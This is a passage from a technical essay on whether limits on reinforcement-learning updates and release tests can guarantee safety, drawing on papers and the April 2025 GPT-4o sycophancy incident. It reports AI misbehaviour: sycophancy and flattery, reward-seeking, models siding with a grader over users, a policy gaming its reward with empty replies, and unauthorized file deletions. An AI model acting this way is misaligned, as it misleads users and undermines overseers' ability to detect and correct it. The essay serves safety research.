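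KL divergence therefore seems to be a useful warning of broad damage to a model's abilities. But average benchmark scores are a weak test, because a model can keep its scores in science and coding while becoming more flattering or refusing less often. An average can also fail to reflect a complete reversal of behavior in a rare context, as the proof about average and largest divergences showed.

### Traits that spread with the reward

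Training can strengthen a trait that the reward does not measure. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) studies this with the Price equation, a formula from evolutionary biology. Applied to a policy, with the probability ratio of each whole response in the place of reproductive success, the equation becomes

change in a trait's average = covariance of the ratio and the trait, under the old policy.

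Suppose 10% of a model's responses flatter the user, and an update makes those responses 1.1 times as likely on average. Flattery then rises to 11%, and ten such updates would raise it to 26%. The arithmetic is the same whether flattery causes the high reward or merely occurs more often in the thorough answers that earn it.

*Trait Hitchhiking* illustrates this with a simple policy, trained with GRPO, that chooses from a fixed set of actions. The reward depended only on a hidden measure of each action's quality. A trait positively correlated with quality became more common and a negatively correlated one became rarer, although neither affected the reward. A trait that no available action displayed could not spread.

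The equation also implies that limiting the spread of the ratio limits the change in every trait, because a covariance cannot exceed the product of the two standard deviations. This limit is loose for rare traits. If the ratio for whole responses has a standard deviation of 0.2, a trait found in 1% of responses can rise to about 3% in one update. The limit applies only to the kinds of prompts used to measure the ratio, so it does not rule out emergent misalignment on other prompts.

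Which traits spread may also depend on how varied the training is. A forum post, *Physics of RL*, uses a toy model to compare reward-seeking, or reasoning about how to get reward, with habits that earn reward without it. In the model, more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely to prevail, even if it was very rare at the start. Højmark and colleagues found related evidence in versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a training run without safety training. They taught each version that its grader and its users or developers wanted different things, and later versions sided with the grader more often.

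Good traits can also spread. At OpenAI, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues used reinforcement learning on realistic scenarios to train traits such as truthfulness and awareness of risk. The training improved behavior on dozens of benchmarks, including in areas it did not cover. A KL limit would treat this change the same as an equally large change for the worse.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

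OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update that unexpectedly made GPT-4o noticeably more *sycophantic*. OpenAI finished releasing the update on April 25, 2025, in ChatGPT, which had about 500 million weekly users. The new version flattered people, and it also validated their doubts, fueled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI began to withdraw it three days later.

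The update combined several changes, including better use of memory, fresher data and a new reward signal from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each had looked beneficial when tested separately. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. OpenAI also thought the user ratings probably made the shift larger, because people sometimes prefer agreeable answers.

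OpenAI does not report the KL divergence between the two versions, so we cannot conclude from this case that a small measured change caused the problem. But the KL divergence for this kind of change can be small. Suppose a model endorses a user's bad plan 20% of the time before an update and 80% of the time afterwards, but otherwise writes the same way. The KL divergence is then about 0.8 nats per response, or less than 0.002 nats per token over 500 tokens. If such plans come up in 5% of conversations, the average over all conversations is about 0.04 nats per response.

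Smaller updates alone would probably not have prevented the problem, because the reward had come to favor agreeable answers. A tight limit on distance from the previous release might have reduced the effect, but it would also have held back the improvements OpenAI wanted.

OpenAI's usual measurements missed the change too. Its automated tests generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. None of the tests used to approve releases tracked sycophancy. Some expert testers had reported that the model's behavior "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI, which had expected the update to be fairly subtle, released it anyway because users had responded well. Afterwards, OpenAI began adding tests for sycophancy to its release process and committed to blocking releases over problems with a model's behavior, even when other measurements look good.

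## What a safety limit on updates would have to guarantee

Supporters of small updates hope that when a change turns out badly, people will usually notice and undo it before it does much damage, as happened with the GPT-4o update.

### The case for small steps

If a system's behavior changes only a little between checks, overseers can notice a bad trend while it is still mild and return to an earlier version. Some alignment researchers therefore want developers to increase an AI system's stakes, task length and autonomy gradually. They suggest, for example, letting the KL divergence from a known safe policy grow in steps. Each version could also help people supervise the next one before it gets any power.

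Suppose a policy takes a harmful action once in 1,000 visits to a certain state, and no update can multiply the probability of any action by more than 1.2. Overseers check the policy after every five updates and stop training if the rate exceeds 3 in 1,000. A policy that barely passes can reach about 7.5 in 1,000 (3 × 1.2⁵) by the next check. Without the limit, it could take the harmful action on every visit by then.

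PPO's clipping does not enforce a limit on how far behavior changes per update, but a stricter method might. Even then, the limit would keep training safe only if the starting policy were safe, harm grew gradually, checks detected the trend, and people could reverse the damage.

The starting policy is often only an imitation of people the designer trusts, and a new policy can be close to the imitation without being close to the people. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, by Cohen and colleagues, proves this with a simple case. Suppose the trusted people never take a certain action, while the imitation and the new policy both take it 1% of the time. The new policy's KL divergence from the imitation is zero, and the people's KL divergence from the imitation is only 0.01 nats. But the new policy's KL divergence from the people is infinite, because it sometimes takes an action they never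 take.

Checks on the average score or the final result can also miss large temporary losses on one kind of task. *TAME* (Hamm and Zhang, 2026) studied a language model that repeatedly rewrote its own instructions for six kinds of math task. When the program accepted edits based only on their average score, performance on at least one kind of task fell more than 20 percentage points below its starting level in 13 of 30 runs, although the average had risen in all 13. In one run, the average rose from 39% to 61% while the geometry score fell from 29% to 8%. Later edits repaired all these losses, so a test of only the final instructions would have missed them.

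Harm may not grow gradually. A network learning to multiply might memorize individual answers for a long time, then learn a general method and suddenly be able to multiply many more pairs of numbers. Critics of KL budgets say that a budget may work against random errors but not against an optimizer, because the danger can lie in a small part of the policy's behavior, such as a model no longer refusing requests in a one-in-a-million context. Defenders of gradual release reply that it is still much safer than a sudden leap to high stakes. At least one critic agrees but doubts that developers will be able to release gradually.

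Restoring an old policy does not undo harm the new one has already done, such as deleting a file. Laroche, Trichelair and Tachet des Combes (2017), in *Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping*, point out that many systems run on separate devices that nobody can patch quickly. In farming and clinical trials, the outcome of a decision may take years to appear, so a bad update can do damage for a long time before anyone notices.

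### What the limit would need

A safety limit needs a measure tied to harm, such as the rate of injuries, deleted files or dangerous answers. KL divergence is not tied to harm. A cap on the ratio of each action's new probability to its old one comes closer, because it keeps a rare harmful action rare in each state, but it does not limit how often the policy reaches the states where that action does damage.

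The limit also has to cover states that are missing from the batch, because updating shared parameters changes behavior there too. A method could keep the old behavior in unfamiliar states, have the agent ask a person for help, or test those states separately.

A safety limit's guarantee should hold in the worst case or with a stated confidence. For example, a designer can weigh "We are 95% confident that fewer than 1 in 1,000 responses are dangerous" against the stakes. A report that the average KL divergence was small provides neither kind of guarantee.

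A safety limit would have to test the policy after each update and be able to reject it. PPO clipping does neither, and TRPO's line search tests only batch averages.

Small changes add up, so the limit needs a budget over all updates. A program can compare each new policy with a fixed starting policy, or limit the total level of harm rather than the change in harm. The chance of a mistaken approval also accumulates, so the budget has to cover it.

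Finally, the limit would have to allow large corrections. Suppose a policy takes a harmful action half the time. If each update can lower a probability to no less than 0.8 times its old value, training needs at least 28 updates to bring that rate below 1 in 1,000. A good limit would allow this correction in one update while still restricting changes for the worse. It could not exempt every decrease in probability, because a model could then stop asking for confirmation before it deletes files.

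### Limiting measured costs

Achiam and colleagues designed Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO) to limit harm directly. The designer supplies a cost function, such as 1 for every step in an unsafe state, and a limit d on the expected discounted total. Each update maximizes the surrogate objective under two conditions:

- old policy's cost + average cost advantage / (1−γ) ≤ d
- average KL divergence ≤ δ

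The cost advantage is the extra future cost of an action compared with the old policy's average. The left side of the cost condition forecasts the new policy's cost from states the old policy visited, so it can be wrong for the same reason as the reward forecast. As with the return, the worst-case error at δ = 0.01 and γ = 0.99 is 1,400 times the largest average advantage. If each step costs at most 1, the total discounted cost can't exceed 100, so the theorem is useful only if the largest average cost advantage is below about 0.07.

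The experimental results were much better than this worst case. In one task, simulated robots earned reward for running in a wide circle but had to stay inside a narrower safe area. In another, they collected apples and had to avoid bombs. CPO kept the average cost close to the limit in every task, while TRPO, which ignored the cost, exceeded the limit.

Fixed penalties were hard to set. For a four-legged robot on the circle task, a penalty weight of 1 led to very large costs, and with a weight of 5 the robot never learned to earn any reward. CPO found a suitable balance without this tuning. In most tasks, it also had a safety margin, because the cost it limited included the predicted chance of entering an unsafe state soon.

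CPO handles accumulation well because d limits the level of cost, so small increases over many updates all count against the same limit. But its line search relies on estimates from the old policy's data and doesn't account for their uncertainty. The KL limit also slows corrections. When a policy exceeds the cost limit and no allowed step can fix it, CPO takes a recovery step that only reduces the cost, and that step must stay within the same KL limit.

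### Tests that can reject a policy

Another approach tests the updated policy instead of limiting the size of the update. *High Confidence Policy Improvement* (Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh, 2015) presents an algorithm for which the user chooses a performance floor and an error probability δ. The probability that the algorithm returns a policy below the floor is at most δ.

Thomas, Castro da Silva and colleagues (2017), in *On Ensuring that Intelligent Machines Are Well-Behaved*, extended this idea from performance to harm. Their *Seldonian* algorithms, which take their name from a character in Isaac Asimov's *Foundation*, satisfy

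Pr( g ≤ 0 ) ≥ 1 − δ.

In the reinforcement-learning version, g is the expected harm under the new policy minus the expected harm under the initial one. The user defines harm and only needs to be able to recognize it when it occurs.

In a simulation of type 1 diabetes, the policy chose how much insulin a person should inject before a meal, and harm meant dangerously low blood sugar. A standard algorithm often proposed policies that made low blood sugar more common, even though its reward penalized it. The Seldonian algorithm never did so in 200 trials, and it could improve on the initial treatment with three to six months of data. The guarantee doesn't limit how far the policy moves, so such an algorithm could remove a harmful behavior in one update.

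Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, applied the same framework to language models. They train one model to score how helpful a response is and another, the cost model, to score how harmful it is. After training the policy, they measure the costs of m responses to prompts that they held back, and calculate

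upper bound = average cost + t × standard deviation / √m,

where t depends on δ and m. If the upper bound is at or below the allowed cost, the algorithm returns the new policy. Otherwise it returns "No Solution Found", and the developer can keep the old model.

At δ = 0.1, the algorithm returned no unsafe model in 30 trials with a 1.5-billion-parameter model. If the trials were independent, this would show with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 9.5%, just under the 10% limit set by δ. But every candidate passed the safety test, so the experiment included no case of the test rejecting an unsafe one.

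The guarantee also covers only the average score from the cost model. If 99 responses score −5 and one scores +50, the average is −4.45, which passes a limit of zero. Chittepu and colleagues note that the guarantee assumes the same mix of prompts in training and in use, an assumption that would fail if users rephrased harmful requests to avoid detection.

The choice of statistical test matters too. *Reinforcement Learning for Strategic Recommendations* (2020) reserves the word "safe" for algorithms whose guarantee needs no false assumption. An algorithm that uses a t-test is only "semi-safe", because it treats the sample average as normally distributed. That approximation is inaccurate for rare harms. Suppose a model gives a dangerous answer once in 10,000 responses, and a tester labels 4,000 responses as dangerous or not. There is a 67% chance that none is dangerous. If none is, the sample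 average and standard deviation are both zero, so the t-test's upper bound on the rate of dangerous answers is also zero. An exact calculation would give an upper bound of about 7.5 in 10,000.

Testing a new policy on the old policy's data requires reweighting each recorded sequence by how much more likely the new policy would be to produce it. Laroche and colleagues cite earlier work showing that the amount of data this requires can grow exponentially with the length of the sequence. Running the new policy avoids the reweighting, but the trials must take place where the policy cannot do damage.

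Each additional test adds to the risk of accepting an unsafe policy. The 2015 paper put the probability of accepting at least one in k rounds at no more than 2δ. *Errata for “High Confidence Policy Improvement”, ICML 2015* (Thomas, 2017) corrects this bound to kδ, or 1 if that is smaller. With δ = 0.05, the bound reaches 1 after 20 updates and guarantees nothing. To keep the total risk over 100 updates at 5%, each test has to use δ = 0.0005.

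### Keeping the old behavior where data are scarce

None of these tests protects behavior in situations missing from the test data. Safe policy improvement with baseline bootstrapping (SPIBB), a method from Laroche and colleagues, changes the policy only where there is enough evidence. It counts how often each action appears in the data for each state. If the count is below a threshold N, the new policy copies the old policy's probability for that action. The new policy can redistribute probability only among actions that reach the threshold, so it behaves the same as the old policy in any state that never appears in the data.

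The method comes with a guarantee. With probability 1−δ, the new policy's true return falls short of the old policy's by at most

[4V/(1−γ)] × √( (2/N) × ln(2SA × 2^S / δ) ) − estimated gain,

where V is the largest possible return, S is the number of states and A is the number of actions. The main experiment used a grid with 25 states and four actions, a largest return of 1 and γ = 0.95. At N = 20 and δ = 0.05, the term before the estimated gain is about 128, far more than any possible loss. Bringing it down to 0.1 would take about 33 million observations of every action that the method is free to change.

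As with trust regions, the results were much better than the theory guarantees. Laroche and colleagues generated 100,000 datasets and looked at the worst 1% of the resulting policies. Ordinary training sometimes produced catastrophic policies because it favored actions that had done well once or twice by luck. SPIBB almost always avoided such policies. In a helicopter simulation with a neural network, SPIBB improved on the old policy even in the worst 10% of runs when N was at least 8, while ordinary training made the policy worse on average.

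A variant of SPIBB lets the policy make a rarely tested action less likely, but never more likely. A safety limit similarly needs to leave room for corrections. The variant lost SPIBB's formal guarantee, since an action that looks bad in a few samples may be valuable, but it usually performed better and more safely than the original. It was slightly worse when the data came from random actions. Laroche and colleagues explain that the old policy's actions tend to be better than average, an advantage the variant could not use with random data.

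*Safe Policy Improvement with Soft Baseline Bootstrapping* (Nadjahi, Laroche and Tachet des Combes, 2019) replaced the threshold with a limit that tightens as uncertainty grows. Both methods protect the return, so they protect people only if the return includes the harm. They are also hard to apply to language models, because almost every context is new and nearly every count would be zero. They would need a rule for which contexts are similar enough to count together, like the distance between states used in the helicopter experiment.

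### Staying close to a trusted policy

A fixed limit on total KL divergence restricts how far changes can add up over many updates, but Cohen and colleagues prove that it can fail in new situations when the reference policy imitates trusted people. In their theory, an ideal imitator assigns weight to every computable explanation of those people's behavior, with more weight on simpler ones. When something happens for the first time, the imitator therefore assigns some probability to simple responses that the people would never actually make, such as maximizing the reward.

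If describing the switch to maximizing the reward takes n extra bits of program, the imitator gives that behavior a weight of at least about 2^(−n). A policy that makes the switch therefore has a KL divergence from the imitator of at most about n × ln 2 nats, or 14 nats for 20 bits. This bound stays the same however long the policy goes on maximizing the reward. More training data barely helps, because simple events that have never happened before keep occurring.

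Cohen and colleagues tested part of this argument with Mixtral, an open language model. The trained policy played a teacher, the original model played a student, and the policy was rewarded for positive sentiment in the student's replies. They built the policy network so that its KL divergence from the original model could not exceed a fixed total for the whole conversation, which is a stricter limit than a penalty and far stricter than clipping.

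With a KL budget of 20 nats, the teacher learned to send empty replies. The student then sent empty replies too, which the reward program scored as neutral, at 0.5 out of 1. Most of the KL divergence came from the first few empty replies, after which the original model also assigned high probability to more of them. With a budget of 10 nats, the teacher learned the same behavior less reliably. GPT-3.5 rated the original model's conversations better than the 20-nat policy's in 89% of comparisons and better than the 10-nat policy's in 85%.

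A budget of 10 nats allows behavior that the original model would produce about once in 22,000 conversations. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real teachers would respond with repeated silence. Making the conversations longer lowered the KL divergence per token but did not make the silence less frequent. The experiment shows that a tight limit can hold exactly and still permit an obvious failure, though it did not test a dangerous policy.

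Limiting total variation (TV) would be worse, because the policy could move all the permitted probability to an action the trusted people never take.

Cohen and colleagues propose a more cautious reference policy, which gives each action the lowest probability that any plausible model of the trusted people gives it. Suppose the delivery robot reaches an unfamiliar junction, and two models of its human operators disagree:

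| | Left | Straight | Right | Ask for help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 | – |
| Model 2 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0 | – |
| Cautious reference | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0 | 0.2 |

The lowest probabilities across the plausible models add up to only 0.8, so the robot asks for help with probability 0.2. If one of those models is correct, every policy within a given KL limit of the reference built this way is also within that limit of the real operators' policy, so an action the operators would never take stays impossible. Nobody yet knows how to compute such a reference for a large language model, and the limit would also block good actions that no operator would think of.

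Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Policy Control*, enforce a ratio limit when the policy acts, not while it trains. They start with a safe policy and an optimized one, and choose each action with a probability proportional to

min( optimized probability, β × safe probability ).

The computer draws an action from the optimized policy and accepts it with a probability that depends on the ratio between the two policies. If it rejects the action, it draws again. Suppose β is 2, and a harmful action has a probability of 0.001 under the safe policy and 0.3 under the optimized one. The formula lowers 0.3 to 0.002, which is β times 0.001, and leaves the remaining 0.7 unchanged. Dividing by their sum gives the harmful action a final probability of 0.0028, about 2.8 times its probability under the safe policy, so the ratio ends up above β. The method limits only increases in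 probability, so harmful actions can still become much rarer at once.

The program chooses β using recorded losses from earlier policies, reweighted to estimate the loss under each candidate. It raises β until the estimate would exceed the risk α that the user accepts. The estimate includes one imaginary case with the largest possible loss, so for α = 0.001 and losses between 0 and 1, the program needs at least 999 recorded cases, even if none of them was harmful and the new policy hardly differs from the old one.

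The guarantee allows the expected loss to exceed α by an amount that depends on how much β would change if one recorded case were different. Prinster and colleagues tested the limit on a very small language model that proposed artificial sequences modeled on biological ones. Without the limit, more than 80% of the proposals eventually broke the rules. With it, they could keep the rate near the level they chose. Accepting a risk above 0.6 gave slightly better results than having no limit, because the model wasted fewer attempts. A risk that high is reasonable when a failure is only a bad proposal, but not when it is an injury. The guarantee also covers only the average risk across contexts, so the risk in a rare context can still be high.

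| | Limits harm | Protects unseen states | Claim | Tests the new policy | Budget over updates | Large corrections |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CPO | yes, through a cost function | no | worst case, usually too loose | estimates from old data | fixed cost limit | slowed by the KL limit |
| Seldonian algorithms | yes, as the user defines it | no | stated confidence | yes | only if δ covers all tests | yes |
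| SPIBB | only if the return includes it | yes | stated confidence, very loose | no | no | only where data are plentiful |
| KL limit with a cautious reference | no | yes, if a plausible model is correct | stated confidence | no | fixed reference | only toward trusted behavior |
| Conformal policy control | yes, through a loss | only on average | average loss | estimates from old data | fixed safe policy | yes |

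No method in the table meets every requirement. A combination might come closer, such as a rule that keeps the old behavior in unfamiliar states and a separate test that can reject the finished policy. The test would still need enough data to detect harm.

### How many trials a rare harm requires

Suppose an AI assistant deletes a file without permission in 1 of every 1,000 tasks before a training update. How many test tasks would it take to show that these deletions are no more frequent after the update?

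No number of trials can rule out a tiny increase, so the tester must choose a margin. Suppose the tester wants to catch a doubling from 1 in 1,000 to 2 in 1,000. If the new rate is 2 in 1,000 or higher, the assistant should pass at most 5% of the time. If the rate has not changed, the assistant should pass at least 90% of the time, so that the program doesn't keep rejecting harmless updates.

A simple test would run 1,497 tasks and reject the update after any unauthorized deletion. An assistant whose deletion rate had doubled to 0.2% would pass 5% of the time, because 0.998^1497 ≈ 0.05. But an assistant still at the old rate of 0.1% would pass only 22% of the time. To pass the second assistant more often without also passing the first, the test needs more tasks and has to tolerate some deletions.

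With 12,750 tasks, the tester can accept the update if there are 17 deletions or fewer. At the old rate, one would expect about 13 deletions, and the assistant passes about 90% of the time. At the doubled rate, one would expect about 26, and it passes about 5% of the time. The number of tasks rises in inverse proportion to the rate of harm:

| Rate before the update | Trials to rule out a doubling | Trials to rule out a 20% rise |
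|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 1,300 | 24,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 13,000 | 240,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 130,000 | 2.4 million |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 13 million | 240 million |

The last column uses a factor of 1.2, the upper end of PPO's usual clip range. Confirming that the rate of a 1-in-1,000 harm has grown by less than this factor takes about 240,000 trials.

These numbers assume that the tester already knows the old rate. If not, ruling out a doubling takes roughly 36,000 trials of each policy. Grading mistakes also increase the number of trials needed. Suppose a grading program catches every real deletion but wrongly flags 1% of harmless tasks. False alarms then outnumber real deletions by about ten to one, and the test needs about 100,000 trials even if the tester knows the false-alarm rate exactly.

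A series of updates needs stricter tests. To keep the total chance of approving a doubling below 5% over 100 updates, each test needs a δ of 0.0005. Each test then takes about 32,000 trials, or 3.2 million for the whole series. Each test also has to compare the new rate with the original 1 in 1,000. If the tests used the previous policy's rate instead, many updates that raised the rate by half would pass, and ten such updates could raise it from 1 in 1,000 to 58 in 1,000.

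Hamm and Zhang prove a similar result for tests that allow each category of task to lose a small amount η. If the test compares each version with the one before it, k accepted changes can lower a category's score by k × η. If it compares each version with the starting one, the total loss cannot exceed η plus twice the measurement error. In simulations with strong conflict between categories, some category fell more than 20 percentage points below its starting score in 20% to 58% of runs when the test used the previous version, and in under 1% when it used the starting version.

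Testing dangerous situations directly takes far fewer responses than random sampling. Random sampling would need about 3 million responses for a 95% chance of meeting, even once, the one-in-a-million context in which the model stopped refusing. If a tester writes that request, the first few answers will almost certainly reveal the change. If the model instead refuses 29 times in a row, the tester can be 95% confident that it complies with the request less than 10% of the time. This method works only for dangers that somebody has thought of, a limitation Thomas and colleagues also state for Seldonian algorithms.

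### From release tests to training

Developers can run such tests once, before release, as OpenAI now does for sycophancy, or repeatedly during training. Testing only before release takes much less work. Intermediate versions of a language model usually act only inside the training environment, and a temporary fault may do no harm if it cannot affect anything outside. Checks during training matter more when a system learns while serving people or operating equipment, because each intermediate version can cause damage.

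Most of the extra computation would go into generating the test responses. In the stability experiments by Qi and colleagues, each update used 512 responses. A test with 12,750 responses after every update would produce about 25 times as much text as training, and the stricter test for a series of 100 updates would produce about 63 times as much. Running the 12,750-response test once every 100 updates would add only about 25% to the text generated in training. But a failed test could then mean discarding up to 100 updates, and the policy could change much more before anyone noticed.

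Developers could reduce the number of test questions by reusing the same ones. Training must not adapt to them, so Hamm and Zhang release only the verdict of each test, accept or reject. Even the verdicts reveal some information about the questions over time, so a reusable test set has to be larger than one used once. Suppose a developer tests 100 proposed changes in six categories, accepts at most 20 of them, and wants every measurement to be accurate to within 5 percentage points. By their formulas, writing new questions for every test would take about 2,200 per category each time, or 220,000 per category over all 100 tests. A reusable set needs only about 21,000 per category, but the developer has to generate more responses because each new version must answer the whole set.

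Strict tests also reject many good changes. In Hamm and Zhang's simulations, 100 questions per category left so much uncertainty that the program accepted only one change in 18,000 runs. With moderate conflict between categories, 1,200 questions preserved 42% of the improvement that perfect measurement would have allowed, and 20,000 questions preserved 86%. With strong conflict, the figures were 14% and 77%. These simulations changed a system's components or instructions, not a neural network's parameters, so the percentages may differ for PPO.
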